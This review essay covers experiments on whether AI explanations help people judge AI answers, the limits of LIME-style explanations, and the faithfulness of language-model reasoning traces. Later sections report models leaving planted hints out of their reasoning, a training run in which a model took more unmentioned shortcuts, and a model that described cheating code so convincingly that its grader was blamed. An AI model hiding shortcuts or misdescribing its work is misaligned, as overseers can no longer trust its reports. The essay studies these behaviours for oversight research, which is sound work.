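Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference. Agreement with wrong answers was also already so high that it had less room to rise. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. If half of Theta's answers had been right, people would have been right 44.5% of the time with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

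Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers revealed the error by contradicting themselves. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these wrong answers about 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the questions may have differed in other ways too.

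Many models now also produce a reasoning trace, a long passage of working generated before the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were right. The participants could not easily check the answers themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

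| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the AI's full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was as large with the trace as with arguments for and against the answer. People who saw both sides were more suspicious of wrong answers, which matters when accepting an error is worse than rejecting a right answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that 7-point difference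 could easily be due to chance. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides really help people tell the difference.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Asking users which explanations they find helpful, as developers often do, is a poor way to find out which ones help. In the exam experiment, when people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and correctly judged whether an answer was right 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

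People can also prefer a format that makes errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had produced in six formats, after planting a single error in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound examples. When GPT-5 set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound examples. Yet slightly more people named the plan format as their favourite (26%, compared with 22% for plain steps). Each person looked for errors in each format only once, so these percentages are rough, but a difference of nearly 40 points in finding errors is large enough to take seriously.

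People can also like an advisor's reasons while disagreeing with its advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for family. They measured each person's values with a questionnaire and created three AI advisors to match:

- one recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared
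- one recommended that option for reasons the person did not share
- one gave reasons the person shared but recommended the opposite

When participants chose which advisor to ask about a dilemma, they picked the one that shared their reasons but made the opposite recommendation 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. This preference weakened when they considered giving the advisors new tasks. They chose no advisor 12% of the time for a consultation and 38% of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf.

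These dilemmas have no right answers, so the experiment could not measure appropriate reliance. The questionnaire may also have been a poor measure of what people wanted to do. Still, the results suggest that people want reasons partly to help them think a problem through, and that they may value a thoughtful opponent for this. The results also suggest that people can like an advisor's reasons without being willing to let the advisor decide.

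### Explanations for people who trust too little

Most of these experiments treat persuasion as a danger, but a little of it might help someone who keeps rejecting good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this on laypeople answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing invented patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they decided alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

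Doctors' trust predicted their next mistakes well. When they disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they stuck to their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low, and 40% of the time otherwise. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high, and 8% of the time if it was lower.

Srinivasan and Thomason then compared people who never saw explanations, people who always saw them, and people who saw them only when their trust had fallen to 4 or below. In the last group, under-reliance at those low-trust moments was 13–31% lower than in the group that never saw explanations, and final decisions were 10–19% more accurate. Over-reliance did not rise enough to cancel the benefit, so people weren't just accepting more advice whether it was right or wrong.

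Always showing explanations worked less well and made doctors less accurate overall. It helped doctors when their trust was low but did harm at other times, when they were not overly sceptical and apparently relied on the explanations too much. Among laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, constant explanations even increased under-reliance when trust was low. The researchers suspect that these participants had seen so many explanations for wrong answers that they stopped believing any of them.

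The opposite treatment helped people with very high trust. When trust rose above 8, one group saw one or two reasons the AI might be wrong, which reduced their over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%. If the same explanation can help a sceptic and mislead an enthusiast, an experiment that averages over both may find no effect. This could explain some of the mixed results elsewhere.

In the experiment, some of the benefit may have come from a delay, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding whenever they saw a supporting explanation. Explanations can also change whose trust falls, so the low-trust moments in different groups may not be comparable. A real system would have to keep asking users how much they trusted it, because the researchers could not infer this accurately from behaviour.

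A deeper problem is that this policy responds to the user's trust and not to the quality of the AI. It worked because the AI was right often enough to be worth listening to, 64% or 71% of the time depending on the version. If the AI had been right only a fifth of the time, low trust would have been warranted, but the same policy would still have encouraged people to trust the AI more.

### What the pooled evidence shows

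The largest reviews also differ on how consistently explanations increase trust, and neither can show whether the extra trust was deserved. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI Applications in Health Care* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust depending on how complex and coherent they were.

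*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of performance in 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved anything like current language models. The average effect of explanations was also close to zero, but they could still help in some tasks and do harm in others.

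Two earlier experiments did much to lower expectations for explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people could not improve much by copying the AI. Explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues later found a similar effect with a language model. Warren and colleagues did not find this effect, perhaps because their participants could see the evidence, or because their explanations pointed to specific passages in it.

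*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from a model that made systematic errors, such as diagnosing pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heatmaps, which might have exposed the bias by showing that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the image. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

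### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people check an AI's answer when the likely benefit seems worth the effort. Some researchers had concluded that over-reliance was more or less inevitable, because people would take any explanation as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that explanations failed in earlier experiments because they saved people too little effort. For example, one AI estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph and explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list was about as hard as estimating the calories from scratch.

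Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the trade-off in words, but a simple inequality captures much of it. Checking is worthwhile when

q × d × B > c,

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error and lead to the right answer, B is the benefit of getting the answer right and c is the cost of checking. A good explanation lowers c or raises d.

They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to the exit as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would notice.

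In small mazes, seeing the path made no difference to over-reliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path over-relied less and made more accurate decisions. Another group got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which was tedious to follow, and over-relied as much as people who had no explanation. Another version turned the path blue where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, though it had only 15 people.

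Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent, which is consistent with the inequality. If a check always succeeds and the AI is wrong one time in five, a check is worth 10 cents on average with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one.

If the AI were wrong only once in a hundred mazes, a check would be worth half a cent even with the larger bonus. Most people would sensibly stop checking, and would then accept nearly every remaining error. This may partly explain why recruiters with a more accurate AI put in less effort in the experiment that Buijsman describes. In a clinic, each check also takes up a busy dermatologist's time, while most of the benefit goes to the patient.

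*In search of verifiability* (2024), by the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person verify the answer. This seems to be the best general account of the mixed results, provided that verifying also takes little enough effort to be worth doing. For example, a person can verify the exit of a maze by tracing a path to it without meeting a wall, but a heatmap gives a dermatologist no comparable way to verify a diagnosis.

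### Results that are harder to explain

The account may be hard to disprove. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into separate claims and links each claim to evidence, which should have made checking easier. People who used it trusted the model less but relied on it just as much, which the researchers attribute to the effort that checking still required. They may be right, but any failure could be explained this way. Buijsman's appeal to real understanding has the same problem.

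A fair test has to set in advance how much effort checking takes, as the maze studies did. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted path would also reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes, but they found no clear reduction. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. The account doesn't specify how hard a task has to be before an explanation starts to help, so it is better for predicting the direction of an effect than where the effect will appear.

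In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced over-reliance even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources but no explanation, participants clicked in about 28% of cases, and agreement with wrong answers was 10 points lower than without sources. If the whole drop came from people who clicked, a little over a third of those clicks would have had to change someone's mind. That seems plausible, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. The result is therefore consistent with the account, although the experiment doesn't establish that clicking caused the drop.

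Reasoning traces seem to fit this pattern too. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), many participants who looked for errors in traces complained that the traces were too long and repetitive to follow, and some searched the web instead. A trace may contain everything someone needs to check an answer but still take too much effort to be worth using. The plain steps in the experiment by Lim and colleagues may have worked so well because they were short.

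Pauses are a more serious exception. In another part of their research, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with very high trust in the AI wait 10 seconds before they could accept its advice. The pause gave them no new information, yet they over-relied less and made more accurate decisions. One could say that the pause removed a reason not to think, since deciding at once no longer saved time. But this means that people could already catch some errors without an explanation. For such errors, developers might do better to add a pause than an explanation.

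The effort of checking also can't easily explain the difference between constant and occasional explanations, since each explanation took the same effort to check in both cases. People's experience of the explanations had changed instead. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept the effects of such experience out of their experiment by not telling people during the main task whether their answers were right. In ordinary use, people form a view of the explanations as well as of the AI, and they may start to skip the explanations or believe them too readily.

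Clinicians could not use the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment to verify a diagnosis, so the account correctly predicts that the heatmaps would be of little help there. But they might have improved reliance in another way, by showing clinicians that the model was unreliable. A clinician would have to notice that the model was responding to the wrong thing and then give less weight to its answer. That is a lot to expect of someone who is new to the model and doesn't know what its heatmaps normally look like, though someone who had used it for months might do better.

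None of these exceptions shows that people do better with explanations they cannot use to check anything. The exam experiment comes closest. People who couldn't solve the problems still judged answers somewhat better after reading arguments or reasoning traces, but they may have been able to check a few of the steps, and the groups were small.

If explanations help mainly by making answers easy to verify, they don't give people much reason to trust the system. Someone who has traced the path to the exit doesn't need to trust the AI that suggested it. This fits Ferrario and Loi's view that reading an explanation is a form of monitoring. But such explanations don't help the dermatologist when she has no time to check the answer, or when nothing on her screen could show whether the mole is cancerous. She then has to rely on what she knows about the program's record.

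An explanation can let people verify an answer without being faithful to how the AI reached it. In the maze experiments, the AI was simulated and the researchers generated the paths themselves, so the paths didn't reflect any AI reasoning. A path that crosses no walls still proves that the exit is right. By contrast, a loan applicant who wants to know whether her brother's debt counted against her needs an explanation that accurately describes what the model did.

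## Whether explanations show how the AI reached its decision

If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that her debts were too high, that explanation gives her grounds to trust or challenge its process only if her debts actually lowered her score. An explanation can sound just as sensible when it misstates how the decision was made.

### Fitting a simple model near one case

LIME, the tool that explains an output by running the model on altered copies of a case, shows how a post hoc explanation can go wrong. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, set out the mathematics behind it. In slightly simplified notation, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

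Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

Here f is the opaque model, and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that more closely resemble the original case, so the sum is small when g and f give similar outputs near that case. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps g short enough to read. The explanation the user sees is g.

Suppose the applicant owes $15,000, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. If D is a person's debt in thousands of dollars, the bank might be using either of these invented models:

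- Model A gives everyone a score of 80 − 2D.
- Model B does the same, except that nobody from the applicant's postcode can score more than 56.

Both models give her 50. To explain this score, LIME might try debts between $13,000 and $17,000, with her own postcode and with others.

| Debt | Model A | Model B, her postcode | Model B, other postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| $14,000 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
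| $16,000 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| $17,000 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| $10,000 (not tried) | 60 | 56 | 60 |

The formula 80 − 2D fits every copy that LIME tried, whichever model the bank uses. LIME therefore gives the same explanation for both models, which is that each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points and postcode makes no difference. The applicant would conclude that she needs to pay off $5,000. Doing so will get her the loan if the bank uses Model A, but under Model B she will score 56, and the bank would reject her even if she had no debts.

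The explanation is accurate about her current score, but it omits the rule she would have most reason to challenge. LIME could have found that rule by testing lower debts, but someone has to decide how far from the original case to test, and Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics alone cannot determine this distance. A counterfactual explanation would have worked better here. A program searching for a change that would get her the loan has to run the bank's actual model, and this would show that paying off debt was not enough.

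Babic and Cohen make a similar point with an imaginary law school that uses a small neural network to select students by their admission test scores and college grades. A straight line approximates the network well for average applicants. But an applicant with an exceptional test score who relied on that line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. The school could fit a different line for her, but applicants who compared their explanations would then find that the school had given them inconsistent rules.

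### The charge of "fool's gold"

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call the benefits of post hoc explanations "fool's gold". The tools that produce these explanations learn to imitate an opaque model's outputs, but the reasons they give are not necessarily the reasons for those outputs. Doctors may get what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how a system works. The explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation.

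Babic and Cohen compare these tools to a court clerk. A prisoner asks why a judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone the judge released had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that he needed one. The judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone released had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk could have found that pattern just as easily.

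The comparison with the clerk slightly understates what LIME can do. The clerk can only look at decisions the judge has already made, whereas LIME reruns the model on altered cases. If T-shirt colour had no effect on the model, changing it would not change the outputs, and LIME would give it little or no weight. Explanations of this kind therefore show which inputs affect the output in cases close to the one being explained. They mislead when someone presents them as an account of the whole process.

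The comparison better fits tools that look only for patterns in past outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a hypothetical program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a second model could use race to imitate the program fairly well and "explain" that the program rated a defendant high-risk because he was black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The criticism does not affect ProPublica's findings about error rates.

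Rudin also argues that no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. This is true, but an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about what it covers, though users can't easily tell what it leaves out.

A heatmap may not show why an AI chose one label over another. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "husky" and "flute" on the same picture of a dog could look almost identical, because heatmaps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. Someone who saw only the husky heatmap would probably find it convincing, since there is a dog in the picture. Rudin complains that researchers usually show the heatmap only for the correct label. A dermatologist could check for this problem by asking for heatmaps for both "melanoma" and "harmless". If both highlight the same part of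 the mole, they give her no reason to prefer either diagnosis.

### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes building readable models, which are their own explanations, instead of explaining opaque ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about equally well. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for data-entry errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

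Readable models can also help developers improve their data. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models let the team find and correct problems in the data, which led to much larger improvements. One obstacle to using readable models is that a company would struggle to charge for each prediction from three rules that anyone could copy.

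The remedy suits credit scoring and parole, where the data already consist of meaningful categories. If the bank had published Model B, the applicant would have seen the rule about her postcode at once. For images and genetic data, Babic, Gerke and colleagues expect that insisting on simple models would often reduce accuracy. They would accept that loss when a hospital allocates scarce dialysis machines, because patients should be able to know the rules in advance, but not in a program that detects abnormal heart rhythms. Rudin, however, thinks developers can make image models readable in some ways without losing accuracy. For example, a model could compare a mole with earlier cases, though a dermatologist might still wonder what it counts as similar.

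The remedy hardly applies to general-purpose language models, which have far too many numerical parameters for anyone to read. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a partial substitute for some questions. A language model translates the question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is a faithful record of the calculation. But many questions can't be put into code, and the program doesn't show how the model translated the question. If the model misreads a question about a drug dose, the program will calculate the wrong dose.

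### When explanations of the same prediction conflict

A hospital that keeps an opaque model could try several explanation tools on it, but the tools may disagree. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about such disagreements. The clinicians discussed a program that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will set off an alarm.

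Participants saw correct warnings for two patients. Each warning came with two lists, produced by different tools, of the three factors that had supposedly contributed most to it. For one patient, the vital sign that set off the alarm was first on one list and missing from the other. For the other patient, both lists included the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The disagreements did not worry participants much, as long as the warnings were accurate. Six indicated that accurate predictions mattered more for their trust than accurate explanations. One nurse would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was the staff's job to work out what was wrong with the patient. That seems reasonable when a warning only prompts someone to examine the patient. It would be riskier if a doctor used the listed factors to choose a treatment.

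Twelve participants also suggested that they would trust a tool more if it matched their own thinking, which could lead them to trust the wrong explanations. The vital sign that set off the alarm describes the patient, but a program that gave its warning hours earlier might have responded to something else. The list that looked wrong to a doctor could then be the one that accurately shows what the program used. Rahman and colleagues used only correct warnings, shown on a desktop prototype, so their study cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a false alarm.

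### Testing the reasons that language models write

Language models can write their own explanations, so there is no need for a second model to imitate them. But a model can still write down a reason that had no effect on its answer, or leave out one that did. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
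3. If the model switches to that answer, they infer that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning trace. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a rate of 25% for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace isn't a sign of openness. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

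Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of the traces where it had changed the answer, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

The results depended heavily on how Young scored the traces. In the main method, another language model judged whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method accepted any trace containing certain wording, such as a reference to the professor's opinion, and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

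| Hint | Main method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A professor favours this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint moves from second-lowest to highest. If a model mentions the professor but then argues for the professor's answer on purely scientific grounds, it is debatable whether the model has admitted the influence. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but used more explicit hints, applied a broader definition of acknowledgement and may have tested an updated version of the model. For these reasons, Young's higher figures aren't good evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025.

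People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a simple keyword search, references to the hint appeared in about 88% of traces but only 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, although they may leave it out because final answers are short. Either way, a doctor who never opens the trace would not know that a colleague's guess, typed into the question, had changed the answer.

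A hint test can reveal an unfaithful trace, but a model that mentions every planted hint may still omit influences that nobody planted. Other tests look for these influences. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers edit the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the model cited as decisive. This would be a good test for a bank. If a model cited an applicant's debts, the bank could reduce them in the application and see whether the decision changed as the stated reason implies.

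Training a model to do well on one of these faithfulness tests may not improve its results on the others. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these tests, although outside researchers have compared 18 leading models.

Written reasoning may be a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the task is difficult. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Similarly, someone who has to write out a long multiplication to get the answer leaves a more informative record than someone who already knew it. By the same logic, people should be most suspicious of a long argument for an answer the model could have produced without one.

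### What happens when training penalises written reasoning

If developers penalise bad reasoning during training, a model can respond by writing less about what it does instead of reasoning better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

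Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and Google did not use it to build a product, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere.

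Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have seen a fall from about 89 to 80, and might have concluded that the training was working. Rewarding a model for explanations that users find reassuring could cause the same problem, since the model could earn the reward by leaving out whatever would worry them.

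### Checking the answer instead of the process

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it lets people check the answer, as the paths in the maze experiments did. A pharmacist, for example, can check each line of a dose calculation against a reference book.

This works only if people do the checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what its author calls a very tentative investigation, which tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that offered chances to cheat. An automatic grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model described them so convincingly that peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader. Reading the code showed that it used different numbers from those in the descriptions, and that the difference mattered.

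A successful check warrants relying on that answer, but not trusting the process behind it, because a bad process can produce a correct answer. The pharmacist therefore has no reason yet to skip the next check. If she checks many doses and finds them correct, the record could gradually come to justify trusting the model with similar ones. Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust extrinsic, and the explanations contribute to it only by making the model's behaviour easier to check.

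The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield defends a different use for unfaithful explanations. As Babic and Cohen describe her view, a bank that rejects an applicant may give her any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if that reason did not drive the decision. Babic and Cohen compare this to a woman telling a man that she won't date anyone under six feet, then going out with someone who is five foot eight. A legitimate reason may show that the rejection was defensible, but the applicant can't safely rely on it when she plans her next application. She might spend a year increasing her income and then be rejected again for the reason the bank never gave her.

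Unfaithful traces can still help people supervise a model. If a model writes that it is going to cheat, a supervisor has good reason to distrust its answer, even if other traces omit such plans. A trace with no sign of cheating is much weaker evidence that the answer is honest, especially if the developer has penalised models for writing about cheating.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who study a model's internal workings can sometimes compare its explanations with what it computes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model said it had added the ones and carried the one, the method taught in schools. The answer was correct and the explanation was plausible, but the explanation did not match the calculation the researchers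 had traced.

Other research looks for information inside a model that its written reasoning leaves out. Young cites research that trained simple programs, called probes, to tell whether a model's answer was correct from its internal activity, even when the written reasoning gave no indication. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A doctor who reads this reasoning might think she is watching the model weigh the evidence when it has already reached its decision. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) is part of newer research that tries to describe a model's computation in words so that people can detect unfaithful reasoning.

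These methods are more useful for catching unfaithful explanations than for replacing them. With a probe, the doctor might learn that an answer is probably wrong but not why. A description of a network's internal workings is itself an explanation, so researchers have to test whether it is faithful. They can do this more directly than with a hint, by altering the part of the network that supposedly produced the answer and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. But this test requires access to the inside of the model, which most hospitals and loan applicants don't have.

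## Whether practice gives users warranted trust or only a habit of relying

Most users cannot look inside a model, so they have to learn about it largely by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn about an AI assistant from a few conversations. University students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, one at a time, and could change their answers. The researchers assigned the answer the model argued for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

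Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

| How often students switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation | Model right in the first four | Model wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

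The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the model had to argue against the answer that each student had been most confidently right about. In the first two, the fifth question was one the student was unsure of. With feedback, students relied much more on a model that had been right. Without it, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. (The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.)

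The conversations were short, students earned nothing for right answers, and the model's messages were meant to persuade, unlike the output of a program that classifies moles. But the pattern was similar when the model only stated an answer. Without feedback, these hints persuaded 19% of students if earlier hints had been right and 16% if they had been wrong. With feedback, they persuaded 25% and 6%, respectively.

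### Telling habit from warrant

These results support the main objection to trial periods. A dermatologist who has used a program for six months may have stopped checking some of its answers because she has learned where it is reliable, or because she hasn't noticed anything go wrong. Her colleagues would see the same behaviour either way, and she might not know the reason herself. In the second case her reliance is only a habit, and it would continue if the program got worse, at least until the mistakes became obvious.

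Warranted trust can be distinguished from a habit of relying by a test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, which checks whether reliance falls when the system gets worse. Jones and colleagues came close to running this test, since their groups differed only in how good the model had been. In their third experiment, a bad record reduced the model's persuasion by 46 percentage points among students who got feedback, but did not reduce it among those who got none.

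In other experiments, people who had practiced with an AI trusted it less when it made mistakes. In one from Austria, 171 people spent seven days using what they believed was an AI study aid. Each day it picked out the important passages in a text before they took a quiz. On the fourth day, it picked the wrong passages for about half of the participants. They rated their trust that day at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 87 for people whose aid was still working. Some people also received explanations of how the aid worked, which made no significant difference to trust while the aid was accurate. After the fault, some were told what had gone wrong and that it was now fixed. Their trust recovered more by the next day, to 85 compared with 80 for those who got no explanation, although the difference between these final ratings could be due to chance.

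The quiz gave people in this experiment an easy way to notice the fault, but a clinic often has nothing comparable. The researchers also measured how people rated the aid, not whether they kept relying on it.

Kahr and colleagues measured trust and reliance in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024). People estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They trusted and followed an accurate model more than an inaccurate one. Over the 20 cases, trust in the accurate model rose and reliance on it did not fall. So people can learn from experience whether a system is good, which leaves the question of why they so often fail to.

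### Missing and late feedback

People usually ask an AI about things they don't already know, so they have trouble spotting its mistakes. Jones and colleagues add that the results of its advice may take a long time to appear, as with a diet, or depend on many other things, as with a job application. A dermatologist likewise may not learn whether she was right to leave a mole alone.

Outside feedback is less important when mistakes are easy to see. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people received advice on the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without being told the right answers. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450, for example, is obviously not an expert. Mistakes are harder to see in two-choice questions or the labeling of moles, where a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

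Users may notice a model's mistakes without becoming warier of it. In the early conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback who initially disagreed with the model adopted 81% of its true answers and only 48% of its false ones, so they evidently had some ability to tell the difference. But students who had resisted a series of false answers were no more wary of the model in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

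Students in the second experiment thought that the model with the bad record had made more mistakes than the one with the good record, but they followed both equally. If a hospital ended a trial by asking doctors to rate a program, the doctors might therefore give sensible ratings and still go on accepting all of its recommendations.

Twenty radiologists in the Netherlands became more confident with practice but did not come to understand the AI system better. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), the radiologists looked for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. Each began with a tutorial on what an AI system could do and where it tended to go wrong. Half of the tutorials only presented this information, while the others also asked questions and corrected the answers. The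 radiologists then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the system's advice. Half of the radiologists also received an explanation with the advice, which listed features such as each nodule's size and margins.

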